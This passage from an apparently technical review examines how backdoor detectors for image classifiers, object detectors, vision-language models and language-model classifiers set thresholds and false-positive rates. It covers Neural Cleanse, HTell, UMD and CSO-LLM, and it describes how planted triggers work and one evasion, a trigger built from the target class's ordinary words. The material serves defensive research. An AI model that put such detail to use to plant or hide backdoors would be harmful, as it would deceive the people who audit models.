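Here p_max is the largest share, s_all is the standard deviation of all K shares, and s_rest is the standard deviation of the shares without the largest. A low score is suspicious. They tested five kinds of attack on three datasets, and each score they report is an average over ten separately trained models:

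| | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models | 0.305 | 0.576 | 0.483 |
| Backdoored models, range over the five attacks | 0.000 to 0.099 | 0.000 to 0.005 | 0.004 to 0.024 |

Ren and Li say that they set a threshold "empirically" and then detected 100% of the backdoors.

**The score.** Ren and Li describe a score of 1 as a uniform distribution and 0 as one class taking everything. But for an exactly uniform distribution, both standard deviations are zero, and the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Even if the tester set the ratio to 1, the score for ten classes would be 0.9. Distributions that are almost uniform can score nearly anything, as these examples with ten classes and 1,000 runs show:

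| Counts | Largest share | Benign score |
|---|---|---|
| 91 for one class, 101 for each of the others | 10.1% | 0.94 |
| 109 for one class, 99 for each of the others | 10.9% | 0 |
| Case A | 13% | 0.59 |
| 300 for one class, 150 for each of four, 20 for each of five | 30% | 0.50 |
| 300 for one class, 77 or 78 for each of the others | 30% | 0.004 |
| 1,000 for one class | 100% | 0 |

The model in the second row barely favours any class, yet it gets the same score as a model that always gives the same answer. The fourth and fifth models favour one class equally strongly, but one looks clean and the other backdoored. The cause is s_rest, which is small whenever the remaining classes have similar shares. More runs do not help if the model's true probabilities are equal, because both standard deviations then come entirely from sampling noise and their ratio does not converge.

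The separation that Ren and Li report still holds despite this flaw. When a model picks one class in nearly every run, 1 − p_max is close to zero, and so is the score. But p_max alone would have detected the same models and is easier to interpret.

A tester needs to know how much the models differ, which an average over ten of them doesn't show. The clean average of 0.305 for CIFAR-100 could come from ten networks that all score about 0.3, or from seven that score 0.40 and three that score about 0.08, which is below the 0.099 average for one of the attacks.

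Ren and Li don't give a false-positive rate for clean models that weren't used to set the threshold. If their 100% includes the ten clean models for a dataset, the test raised no false alarms among them. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, no false alarms in ten models would be compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 26%.

**Depth.** Ren and Li also planted the same kind of backdoor in traffic-sign networks of different depths:

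| Convolutional layers | Benign score of backdoored model |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.253 |
| 7 | 0.066 |
| 8 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 0.003 |

They conclude that the score is reliable only for networks with enough capacity. This fits poorly with the 100% detection they report across all architectures, since 0.253 is not far below the clean average for CIFAR-100.

More seriously, they report no clean models at these depths. Francazi and colleagues found that extra layers strengthen an existing bias in untrained networks. If something similar happens in trained networks with noise in every layer, clean models would also score lower as they get deeper, and a fixed threshold would flag the deepest ones. A few clean networks at each depth would have shown whether the decline comes from the backdoor.

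### Random inputs to the classification head

An image classifier has two parts. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the head, usually the last layer or last few layers, turns the features into class scores. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HTell, a method that skips the backbone and feeds random features straight into the head. HTell needs no images and takes about 13 milliseconds per model.

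In a head with a single layer, the score for class i is

z_i = w_i · h + b_i,

where h is the list of features, w_i is the list of weights for class i and b_i is a constant. For a backdoor to work, the target's score must beat all the others whenever the trigger is present. Training can achieve this by enlarging the target's weights, by changing some of them or by raising its constant. Yu and colleagues argue that any of these changes tends to enlarge the region of features that the head assigns to the target, so random features should land there more often.

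HTell averages the probability that the head gives each class over all the random inputs. It flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold, and names that class as the target. For one architecture, it replaces the average with the square root of the sum of squared probabilities, which gives more weight to a few very confident predictions.

Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the statistic, the type of random numbers and the threshold for each architecture. They chose thresholds that caught as many backdoored models as possible while keeping the false-positive rate below 5%. They then tested HTell on 426 other clean models and 4,850 other backdoored ones. It flagged 99.03% of the backdoored models and nine of the clean ones (2.11%). The 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 1% to 4%.

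This is much stronger evidence than an average over ten models or a single clean baseline. But it is less precise for any one architecture, and each has its own threshold. The 147 clean CIFAR-10 models cover seven architectures, or about 21 models each. Even with no false alarms among 21 models, the upper bound on an architecture's false-alarm rate is 13%.

Yu and colleagues also compared four statistics, one of which is the class-selection frequency:

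| Statistic, highest value over the classes | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Class-selection frequency | 96.5% | 4.9% |
| Highest score on any one random input | 83.7% | 13.0% |
| Average probability | 99.0% | 5.2% |
| Square root of summed squared probabilities | 98.5% | 2.1% |

Simple counting did well here, although it caught only 89.3% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The two probability-based statistics likely did better because a count doesn't include how close the second-placed class came.

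In a separate test with classifiers built on a shared backbone, the threshold for the average probability was 0.179 for house numbers, which have ten classes, and 0.081 for traffic signs, which have 43. If all classes had equal averages, those averages would be 0.1 and 0.023. None of the 60 clean classifiers exceeded the thresholds, so their heads treated the classes fairly evenly. Whole networks often treat classes unevenly when they receive noise images, possibly because a backbone turns all noise images into similar features and the head receives nearly the same input every time.

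The type of random numbers made a large difference. Yu and colleagues tried uniform numbers between 0 and 1 and normally distributed ones:

| Architecture | Better type | Backdoored models flagged, better type | Backdoored models flagged, other type | Clean models flagged, better type | Clean models flagged, other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | uniform | 99.1% | 81.3% | 1.1% | 8.2% |
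| VGG16 | uniform | 98.7% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| EfficientNet | normal | 96.8% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| PreactResNet18 | normal | 98.1% | 57.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

ResNet18 and VGG16 produce only positive features, so uniform numbers resemble what their heads normally receive. The other two models' features can be negative. A tester who picks the wrong kind of numbers misses more backdoors and raises more false alarms.

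Lighter poisoning seems to leave a weaker skew. In tests on three sizes of ResNet, HTell detected all 48 models whose attackers poisoned 10% of the training images, but only 43 of the 48 with 1% poisoned. It wrongly flagged one of the 60 clean models. Yu and colleagues point out that some backdoors may not make any single class stand out, so this kind of test can miss them.

The measured accuracy of rival methods depends heavily on the collection of models. Ren and Li report an average accuracy of 97% for *Neural Cleanse*, but in Yu and colleagues' collection it detected 47% of the backdoored models and flagged 15% of the clean ones. BARBIE flagged 59% of 232 clean models, even after Yu and colleagues retuned its threshold. They suspect this happened because they trained their clean models from scratch with different random seeds, which made the models more varied. HTell's figures also come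 from its developers' collection and might be worse on models from elsewhere.

### Candidate boxes in object detectors

An object detector finds and labels objects in an image. It starts with many candidate boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts the classes of the candidate boxes before NMS.

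The DistScan method assumes that a clean model's class shares will be close to those in the training data, rather than equal across classes. If 40% of the labelled objects were people, about 40% of the candidate boxes should be people too. The tester needs to know these training shares and have a small set of clean images.

DistScan measures the difference between the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

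JS(P, R) = ½ Σ P(k) log(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ R(k) log(R(k)/M(k)).

P holds the shares among the candidate boxes, R holds the shares in the training data, and M is the average of the two. The result is zero if P and R are identical. Like chi-square, it adds up deviations over all classes instead of testing whether one class is picked too often. This suits object detectors, where a backdoor can make objects vanish or add many that aren't there. Wang and colleagues found that attacks with a target class raised that class's share, while the other two kinds of attack shifted many classes at once.

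The DistScan evaluation covered two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, on two datasets. Each of the four combinations had 18 clean models and 18 models for each of three attacks. DistScan classified 97.0% of models correctly on average. In 11 of the 12 comparisons it flagged none of the 18 clean models, and in the other it flagged one.

These figures are too favourable, because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same models. With 18 clean and 18 backdoored models, choosing the threshold this way would give even a useless score an average accuracy of 59%. The signal is clearly real, since 97% is far above that, but the near absence of false alarms does not give a fair estimate of the false-positive rate. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, no false alarms among 18 clean models would give an upper bound of 15% on that rate.

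The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is a better guide because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. DistScan's AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in the 12 comparisons and averaged 0.87 in 18 further settings with other attacks and detectors.

For Faster R-CNN, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of images and the minimum confidence for a candidate box. On one dataset, accuracy was 96.3% with cropped pictures of single objects but 67.6% with ordinary photographs, not much better than a useless score would achieve. On the other dataset, raising the minimum confidence from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%. Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen both settings using the same models on which they report the results. A tester with a different detector could easily choose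 worse settings.

The clean models differed in learning rate, batch size and random seed, but those in each comparison shared a training dataset. Their spread therefore doesn't show how much clean detectors vary when the training data differ.

### Words that a vision-language model imagines

A vision-language model describes images in ordinary text, so it has no fixed list of classes to count. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, count tokens instead. They argue that poisoned training makes a model too ready to use the attacker's target word, but that what the model sees in a picture usually outweighs this tendency. Their method weakens the visual evidence and checks whether one word keeps coming up:

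1. The tester adds noise to an ordinary image until only an outline remains visible.
2. The model describes the image. For each token, the tester doubles the score it gets with the noisy image and subtracts the score it gets with the original. This favours words that the picture does not support.
3. The tester generates a second description with an existing technique that suppresses such imagined words.
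4. The tester keeps only the tokens that appear in the first description but not in the second, and pools them over 100 images.
5. The test statistic is the share of the most frequent token minus the share of the second most frequent.

The tester flags the model if this gap exceeds 2.3 percentage points. Given the first kind of description, one backdoored model with the target word "dog" replaced both a skier and a tennis player with dogs.

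Guo and colleagues set HalluProbe's threshold on a separate group of models, all of one type and with one kind of attack, then kept it fixed for three types of model and six attacks. HalluProbe detected 405 of the 432 backdoored models. It also flagged five of the 72 clean models (two of 24 InternVL2.5, one of 24 LLaVA-NeXT and two of 24 Qwen3-VL), a false alarm rate of 6.9% with a 95% interval of about 2% to 15%.

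The paper repeats these false-alarm counts for each of the six attacks, evidently because the same clean models were used in every comparison. The evidence therefore comes from 72 clean models, not 432. Even 72 may overstate the amount of independent evidence, because most of the clean models of each type are further-trained versions of one original release and may share many of its tendencies.

Guo and colleagues also varied the number of images. With more images, the results varied much less between random selections, but average accuracy rose only slightly and then levelled off. One would expect this if the remaining errors come from differences between models, which extra queries cannot reduce.

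A test based on the gap between the top two tokens could miss a backdoor with two target words, because the gap could be close to zero if the model used both equally often. One of the six attacks plants three target words, yet HalluProbe still detected 68 of the 72 models with that attack. In the example that Guo and colleagues examined, one target word stood out from the other two. They don't know why, so a tester can't count on this happening with other backdoors.

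### Do adversarial examples end up in the target class?

An adversarial example is an image that a search has changed slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. If a backdoor enlarges the region of inputs that the classifier assigns to the target class, a search for any wrong answer might end in that class unusually often, and a tester could count how often it does.

The published results conflict. Studies from 2021 and 2022 found that adversarial examples tended to be classified as the target class, and a March 2026 study of vision transformers, a type of image network, builds on that finding. Another study from the same month found no such tendency in backdoored ResNet-18 models.

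The type of network is one possible reason, since clean networks with different architectures already favour different classes. The kind of search also matters. Abad and colleagues aimed their searches at the target class and usually reached it. This shows that the class is easy to reach, but not that a search aimed at no particular class would reach it more often than others. Aimed searches can also succeed without a backdoor, as Ye and colleagues found with a clean VGG16.

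The size of the allowed change could matter too. A search that allows only a tiny change will probably stop at the nearest wrong class, which for a photograph of a cat might be "dog", whatever the attacker's target is. A search that allows a larger change could reach an enlarged region farther away.

The answer also depends on whether researchers compare the target's share with the uniform share or with that class's share in clean networks. The neuron experiment is evidence that an unaimed search can end at the target, but it altered the network rather than the image. To settle the question for images, researchers would need to run the same unaimed search, with the same limit on changes to the image, on many clean and backdoored networks of each type, and choose the backdoors' targets at random.

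## Controlled experiments that judge one class against the model's other classes

Nearly all of these experiments needed other models that the researchers knew to be clean or backdoored to set a threshold. A tester often has only the suspect model, and Li and colleagues point out that anyone with a clean model for the same task could simply use it instead. The alternative is to compare the suspect model's most extreme class with its other K − 1 classes, assuming that at most one class is a target.

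A tester who compares one class with the model's other classes needs to know how classes differ within a clean model, instead of how clean models differ from each other. This comparison helps if the model has a quirk that affects every class alike. But there are few classes to learn from, and they may differ for reasons unrelated to an attack.

### Neural Cleanse and its anomaly index

The best-known method of this kind is *Neural Cleanse* (2019):

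1. For each class, the tester takes clean images from all the other classes and searches for a patch that makes the model assign most of them to that class. The search penalises large patches.
2. The tester records the size of each patch, which gives K sizes.
3. The tester finds the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution.
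4. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by the scaled MAD. The tester flags the model if a class with an unusually small patch has an index above 2.

For example, suppose ten classes need patches of 20, 52, 58, 61, 64, 66, 70, 73, 79 and 88 pixels. The median is 65, the MAD is 7.5 and the scaled MAD is 11.1. The first class is 45 pixels below the median, so its index is 4.0 and the tester flags the model. The last class has an index of 2.1, but this doesn't suggest a backdoor because its patch is unusually large. One target class among ten has little effect on the median or the MAD, so the method uses them instead of the mean and standard deviation.

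Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as a detection with more than 95% confidence. This is roughly right for one class, because a normal score with a known centre and spread falls more than two standard deviations below the centre 2.3% of the time. But the tester checks every class, and with K independent classes the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97725^K. That is about 21% for ten classes and 63% for 43.

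Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) make a similar criticism in *UMD*. They point out that a threshold of 2 suits a two-sided test of a single clean score. By their formula, keeping the false-positive rate at 5% requires a threshold of about 2.57 for ten classes and 3.04 for 43.

The 21% false-positive rate also holds only if the tester knows the spread exactly, but the tester has to estimate it from ten scores. For normal scores, the scaled MAD of ten values is typically off by about a third. An estimate that is a third too small raises the rate to 62%, and one that is a third too large lowers it to 4%. These two rates average 33%, which is higher than 21%, so overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out.

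### A test on every pair of classes

In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis search each ordered pair of classes separately, which also gives them more scores to compare: 90 instead of ten for a ten-class model. Their pairwise test has five steps:

1. For each source class s and target class t, the tester starts with no change to the images and gradually builds up one pattern, added to all the available clean images of class s. The search stops when the model labels at least 80% of them as t. The tester records the pattern's size, d.
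2. The tester converts each size to its reciprocal, r = 1/d, so that suspiciously small patterns get high scores.
3. The tester sets aside the K − 1 highest scores. A backdoor with one target can involve at most K − 1 pairs, one for each source class. This leaves (K − 1)² scores, or 81 for ten classes.
4. The tester fits a Gamma distribution, a family of curves with a long right tail, to the remaining scores.
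5. The tester calculates the order-statistic p-value for the highest score, 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1)), where G is the fitted cumulative distribution. A p-value below 0.05 leads to a flag.

Step 3 sets aside K − 1 scores even though an attacker may have used only one source class. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis found that a trigger trained on one source class often worked on others too, an effect they call "collateral damage". The scores for those other source classes are also high and would distort the fit if they were included.

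The fit in step 4 has to allow for the missing scores. In a clean model, the nine highest scores are just the upper tail of the ordinary ones, and an ordinary fit to the other 81 would give a curve that falls off too quickly. Let r_min be the lowest of the nine scores set aside. The tester chooses the Gamma curve that maximises

Σ log[g(r_i) / G(r_min)], summed over the remaining scores,

where g is the Gamma density. Dividing by G(r_min) turns g into the density of a score that is known to be below r_min. The fitted curve can then extend above r_min, even though none of the scores used in the fit do.

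Fitting an ordinary curve to all 90 scores would be simpler, but a planted backdoor would then stretch the tail that the tester judges it against. When Xiang, Miller and Kesidis tried this, they detected about half of the backdoors instead of more than 90%.

The tester can also correct for classes that the model naturally confuses. If a model already labels some cats as dogs, the search from "cat" to "dog" will end with a smaller pattern. During the search, the tester records how the share of images labelled "dog" grows with the pattern's size, then fits a polynomial to these points to estimate d₀, the size of pattern that would have produced the initial confusion. The corrected score is 1/(d + d₀).

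### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis trained four groups of 25 networks on CIFAR-10. One group was clean, and the other three had backdoors. The first backdoored group had a four-pixel trigger and one source class, the second had a faint chessboard trigger and one source class, and the third had the chessboard trigger and nine source classes. Both methods had 100 clean images per class. A detection counted only if the method also named the correct target class, and the pairwise test had to name a correct source class as well.

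| Test | Four pixels, one source | Chessboard, one source | Chessboard, nine sources | Clean networks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise test | 92% | 92% | 100% | 0 of 25 |
| Pairwise test, corrected for confusion | 96% | 92% | 100% | 0 of 25 |
| Neural Cleanse, default size penalty | 36% | 16% | 100% | 4 of 25 |
| Neural Cleanse, lower size penalty | 40% | 28% | 100% | 6 of 25 |
| Neural Cleanse, different measure of size | 56% | 64% | 100% | 7 of 25 |
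| Neural Cleanse, patch must work on only half the images | 36% | 16% | 88% | 1 of 25 |

The four Neural Cleanse variants flagged between 4% and 28% of the 25 clean networks. The calculated rate of 21% lies within the 95% interval for three of the variants and just outside it for the other. Because all four were run on the same networks, together they provide little more evidence than one would.

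The pairwise test raised no false alarms on the 25 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 11.3%. A test with a true rate of exactly 5% would flag none of 25 clean models 28% of the time. A looser cut-off of 0.2 is more informative. If the p-values were accurate, the test should have flagged about five clean models at that cut-off, with only a 0.4% chance of flagging none, but the basic version flagged none. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis explain that the clean scores had a shorter upper tail than the Gamma curve. The test was therefore less likely to flag these models than intended.

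It was not strict elsewhere. In the *L-RED* experiment, it raised three false alarms on ten clean networks. Xiang and colleagues later used it as a baseline for UMD, with ten images per class and a stated false-positive rate of 5%. Of ten clean networks per dataset, it flagged three trained on CIFAR-10, eight trained on traffic signs and two trained on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. If the true rate were 5%, ten clean networks would produce eight or more flags about twice in a billion trials.

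The small number of images is again the most likely cause, since a pattern that has to work on only ten images can be much smaller than one that has to work on 100. The networks also had a different architecture, so this comparison can't prove this. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis varied the number of images and found that with ten images per class, the test still detected more than 80% of backdoors. But they tested only backdoored networks, so they could not have seen any increase in false alarms.

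Neural Cleanse flagged only one of the ten clean traffic-sign networks, fewer than the calculation predicts. At a rate of 63%, one or fewer flags would occur in less than one in a thousand sets of ten. Patch sizes are probably far from normally distributed, partly because they can't be negative. If the scaled MAD is more than half the median, even a patch of size zero has an index below 2, so the method cannot flag the model.

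### Few scores and a fitted tail

L-RED again uses one score per class, the reciprocal of the pattern size. As in the pairwise test, the tester fits a Gamma curve to the scores, but now leaves out the highest. This leaves K − 1 scores for a model with K classes, or nine for a ten-class model. The exponent in the p-value is now K.

The L-RED paper describes no adjustment for leaving the highest score out of the fit. The effect can be calculated exactly if the scores follow an exponential distribution, a special case of the Gamma. Suppose a clean model has ten independent exponential scores, and the tester fits an exponential curve to the lowest nine, then uses the order-statistic p-value with an exponent of ten and a threshold of 0.05. The false-positive rate is 16%, even though the type of curve and the exponent are both correct. Fitting all ten scores would lower the rate to 1.2%, but a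 real target's high score would then shift the fitted curve upward and make the target harder to detect.

Xiang and colleagues tested L-RED on 14 clean networks, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and one on each of four other datasets, and it flagged none of them. This gives an upper bound of 19% on the false alarm rate, so the experiment can't rule out a rate of 16%. With only two images per class, L-RED flagged one of the ten clean CIFAR-10 networks and still found 56 of 60 backdoors.

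Using pairs of classes provides more scores but does not make the tail easier to estimate. To keep the false-positive rate at 5% with 90 pairs, the tester has to estimate from 81 scores the level that one clean pair in about 1,750 would exceed. With one score per class, the tester has to estimate the one-in-195 level from nine scores. With 43 classes, it is the one-in-35,000 level from 1,764 scores. In each case, the tester would need about 20 times as many scores to expect even one clean score above the threshold, and so has to extrapolate from the fitted curve.

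The choice of curve can therefore greatly change the false-positive rate. Suppose 90 independent clean scores follow a Gamma distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A tester who uses a normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation will set the threshold at 1.81, expecting a 5% false-positive rate, but the actual rate is about 25%.

This problem was much worse with real scores in an experiment in the UMD paper. Xiang and colleagues judged the reciprocal trigger sizes of all 90 pairs by their median and MAD, assuming a normal distribution and setting the threshold for 90 scores. This test flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 networks at a stated false-alarm rate of 5%. It also flagged all ten at 0.1%, where a pair has to be about 4.2 scaled MADs above the median. The pairwise test, which uses a Gamma curve, flagged three of the same ten.

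Very small p-values from these tests should not be taken literally. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis report a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹³ for a backdoored network with ten classes. The detection is convincing because the backdoor stood out clearly in the histogram of scores, but a fit to 81 scores cannot show that a clean network would produce such a result only once in five trillion trials.

### Classes that differ without an attack

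Even a perfectly fitted null distribution would not help if a clean model's classes differed too much from one another. In a clean network, a tiny change to the input may be enough to turn one class into another, which researchers call an "intrinsic" or "natural" backdoor. The correction for class confusion catches some of these cases, but Xiang, Miller and Kesidis note that two classes can be very similar even when the model rarely confuses them.

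Their own experiment may have involved such a pair, because the backdoors with one source class seem to have caused "automobile" images to be classified as "truck" in every network, and these classes look alike. This similarity could have made the backdoor easier to find, though it was not enough to get any clean network flagged. Choosing the classes at random for each network would have removed the doubt.

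Yang (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, tries to remove the natural differences between classes from the scores. A target class's score comes from both the trigger and the class's ordinary features, while any other class's score comes from ordinary features alone. Yang's method, CSO, uses a few clean images of each class to identify its ordinary features, then prevents the search from relying on them. The other classes' scores should fall sharply, but the trigger's contribution to the target's score should remain.

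CSO-LLM, by Li and colleagues, adapts this idea to language models that act as classifiers. It starts with the margin, which is how much more probable a candidate trigger makes one label than the alternatives. This is a version of the score in *MM-BD*, which needs no clean images and assumes nothing about the type of trigger. But ordinary words can also produce large margins. In a clean model for film reviews, the best three-token phrase had a margin of 0.997, compared with 0.999 in a backdoored one.

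To correct for this, CSO-LLM compares the direction of two shifts in one of the model's inner layers, the shift that a candidate trigger causes and the shift from ordinary examples of other classes to ordinary examples of the target class. It penalizes the candidate more when the two directions align more closely. In a model with the trigger "Tell me seriously", the word "seriously" ranked 830th by margin alone and second with the penalty.

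Li and colleagues tested ten clean models that sorted film reviews into two classes and ten that sorted questions into seven. With the margin alone, the test falsely flagged all 20. With the penalty added, a version that searches over real tokens falsely flagged one, and a faster version flagged three.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by building the trigger from ordinary features of the target class. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent" and the target was "positive", neither version detected any of ten backdoored models. Li and colleagues argue that such an attack is much less stealthy because other words of praise also activate the backdoor. These words had a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger.

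### Several target classes

If a backdoor has several targets, some of the classes used to estimate the null distribution are targets too. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target, so a test that computes one score per class has no clean classes to compare against.

With pairs, most of the scores are still clean. An all-to-all backdoor on ten classes involves only ten of the 90 pairs. The pairwise test sets aside just nine scores, however, and the trigger may work on unintended pairs as well. UMD uses the other scores more carefully:

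1. The tester searches for a trigger for every pair of classes.
2. The tester tries each pair's trigger on every other pair and records how often it works there. If one planted trigger serves all the backdoored pairs, a trigger found for one of them should work on the others.
3. A clustering algorithm selects the group of pairs whose triggers work best on each other and worst on pairs outside the group.
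4. The tester takes the median reciprocal size within the group and measures how far it is above the median of the remaining pairs, in scaled MADs of those remaining pairs.
5. The tester flags the model if the result exceeds Φ⁻¹((1 − α)^(1/N)), where N is the number of pairs outside the group and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. At an alpha of 0.05, the threshold is about 3.2 for ten classes and 4.0 for 43.

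Taking the median of the group protects against natural backdoors, since one unusually small trigger cannot raise it much. Xiang and colleagues tested UMD on five kinds of attack, four of which could have several targets. The detection rates below are averages over the five:

| Training data | Neural Cleanse: backdoored / clean flagged | Pairwise test: backdoored / clean flagged | UMD: backdoored / clean flagged |
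|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 31% / 4 of 10 | 41% / 3 of 10 | 91% / 1 of 10 |
| Traffic signs | 42% / 1 of 10 | 51% / 8 of 10 | 91% / 1 of 10 |
| Imagenette | 30% / 1 of 10 | 27% / 2 of 10 | 85% / 2 of 10 |

On traffic signs, the pairwise test flagged a larger share of the clean networks than of the backdoored ones, and so did Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10. With only ten clean networks per dataset, these differences could be due to chance, but a flag was very weak evidence of a backdoor in either case. Neural Cleanse did much better on single-target attacks, detecting 55% of them on CIFAR-10 and 85% on each of the other two datasets.

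UMD's advantage depends on all the backdoored pairs sharing one trigger. Xiang and colleagues had to extend the method to look for several groups when attacks combined three triggers, each with its own target. The extended version found 28 of the 30 triggers in ten networks and wrongly identified two other groups as backdoors.

### Stated and actual error rates

The methods correct for the choice of the most extreme score in different ways:

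| Method | Scores for K classes | Basis of the null distribution | Exponent | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | K | median and MAD of all scores | none | index above 2 |
| Pairwise test | K(K − 1) | Gamma curve, without the K − 1 highest scores | K(K − 1) | p below 0.05 |
| L-RED | K | Gamma curve, without the highest score | K | p below 0.05 |
| UMD | K(K − 1) | median and MAD of the pairs outside the group | number of pairs outside the group | p below 0.05 |
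| CSO-LLM, five or more classes | K | fitted curve, without the highest score | K − 1 | p below 0.05 |
| CSO-LLM, fewer than five classes | K | none | none | margin above 0.9 |
| Rayan contest entry | K | exponential curve, without the highest score | none stated | p below 0.08 |

The exponent should be K, because any of a clean model's K scores could be the highest. Using K − 1 instead makes little difference; with seven classes, it raises the false-alarm rate only from 5% to 5.8%. Leaving out the exponent, however, makes the p-value far too small.

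UMD's threshold comes from a formula for the highest of N independent normal scores, although its statistic is the median of a group selected in another way. Xiang and colleagues varied the stated error rate and counted flags on the same 30 clean networks:

| Stated false-positive rate | Flags expected among 30 | Flags observed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12 | 7 |
| 20% | 6 | 6 |
| 10% | 3 | 6 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 4 |
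| 1% | 0.3 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 | 2 |

The stated rate falls by a factor of 400, but the number of flags falls only from seven to two. Part of the excess may arise because UMD runs once with each of two trigger searches and flags the model if either run raises an alarm, so the true rate could be twice the stated one. But even a rate of 0.2% would produce two or more flags among 30 networks only about once in 600 trials. A few clean networks score so high that they would be flagged at any reasonable alpha.

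CSO-LLM drops the p-value when there are fewer than five classes. With two classes, removing the highest score leaves only one, which is not enough to measure spread. Li and colleagues instead flag these models if the margin exceeds 0.9, a cut-off that they do not derive from an error rate. To set the strength of the penalty, they test different values on altered copies of the suspect model, some with an extra backdoor they planted. They keep the setting that detects the most planted backdoors while flagging fewer than 10% of the other copies. These copies cannot stand in for clean models, because they may still contain the attacker's backdoor.

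*No Trust Issues Here* (Nafisi, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2025), the entry in the 2025 Rayan AI Contest, adapts MM-BD by starting the search from the internal features of real images instead of random values. It fits a curve to all the class scores except the highest, and flags the model if the highest has a p-value below 0.08. The team tried every candidate distribution in a standard software library and chose the exponential because it best separated clean models from backdoored ones. A curve chosen for that reason need not describe clean scores, so the result is not a true p-value.

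If the exponential curve starts at zero, a p-value below 0.08 means that the highest score is more than 2.53 times the average of the others. If clean models' ten scores were independent and exponential, this rule would flag about 84% of those models. The entry's success suggests that real clean scores vary much less than that, which would make the rule a sensible ratio test, though calling its result a p-value would be misleading.

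Nafisi and colleagues reached 78% accuracy on the contest's private test models, one percentage point behind the winner, while the original MM-BD method reached about 60%. A tuned cut-off can therefore work well on unseen models even if it does not correspond to an error rate. But accuracy counts missed backdoors and false alarms together. If half of the contest's models were clean, 78% accuracy would be consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 0 to 44%.

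## Calibration on a set of clean reference models

A tester who has a set of clean models for the same task can run the same query set through each one, score it exactly as the suspect is scored, and see where the suspect ranks among them. The tester then doesn't need to fit a curve to the suspect's own classes. The method works for scores with any distribution, however much clean models differ, but the reference models must be the same kind of model as the suspect, which is hard to ensure.

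### The rank p-value

Suppose the tester has n reference models and high scores are suspicious. The rank p-value, which statisticians also call a conformal p-value, is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the suspect's) / (n + 1).

If 3 of 99 reference models score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is 4/100 = 0.04.

Its validity depends on exchangeability: if the suspect is clean, swapping it with any reference model must leave the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. The proof is short:

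1. Put the suspect and the n reference models in one list. For each model, let R be the number of models in the list, including itself, that score at least as high as it does. The suspect's p-value is then R/(n + 1).
2. At most k models can have an R of k or less, because the lowest-scoring of them has all the others level with it or above it.
3. A clean suspect is equally likely to be any model in the list, so its R is k or less with probability at most k/(n + 1).
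4. If k is the largest whole number for which k/(n + 1) is at most alpha, this gives P(p ≤ α) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The proof covers tied scores, which can only raise the p-value. Araz and Spannowsky (2026) apply the same p-value to particle-collision data in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*. They point out that adding 1 to the numerator and denominator makes the guarantee exact even for small reference sets.

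Since R is at least 1, the p-value cannot be below 1/(n + 1). With nine reference models the lowest possible value is 0.1, so a test at the 0.05 level would never flag a model, no matter how many queries it used.

### Why the number of classes no longer matters

The score can be a model's largest class share. Under the uniform null, the tester had to correct for picking the highest of ten classes. Here the tester needs no correction, because they make the same selection for every reference model. This holds even though the class counts depend on each other. A search over noise strengths also needs no correction if the tester repeats it on every reference model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* identifies this approach as the Westfall–Young method.

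The largest share doesn't depend on which class has it, so a suspect model that picks "truck" too often will look ordinary if clean models pick "bird" even more often. To catch it, the tester can standardise each class's share using that class's mean and spread across the clean models, then take the largest result as the score.

The tester must rank the suspect against models that were not used to compute those means. Otherwise, each reference model pulls the mean towards its own share and the suspect does not, so a clean suspect looks more unusual than it is. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the general rule that the scoring rule must stay fixed while the tester scores the reference models and the suspect, and must not adapt to either. A tester with 150 clean models might use 51 for the class means and rank the suspect against the other 99. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible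 in Fine-Tune Weights* splits its clean models this way. It scores words rather than classes, and it found the triggers of all three backdoors it tested with standardised scores but none with raw scores.

### The average over reference sets and the set in hand

The proof treats the reference set as random, so the false-positive rate is at most alpha on average over the sets the tester might have drawn. But the tester has only one set, and if its models happen to have low scores, the threshold is too low for every suspect the tester screens with it.

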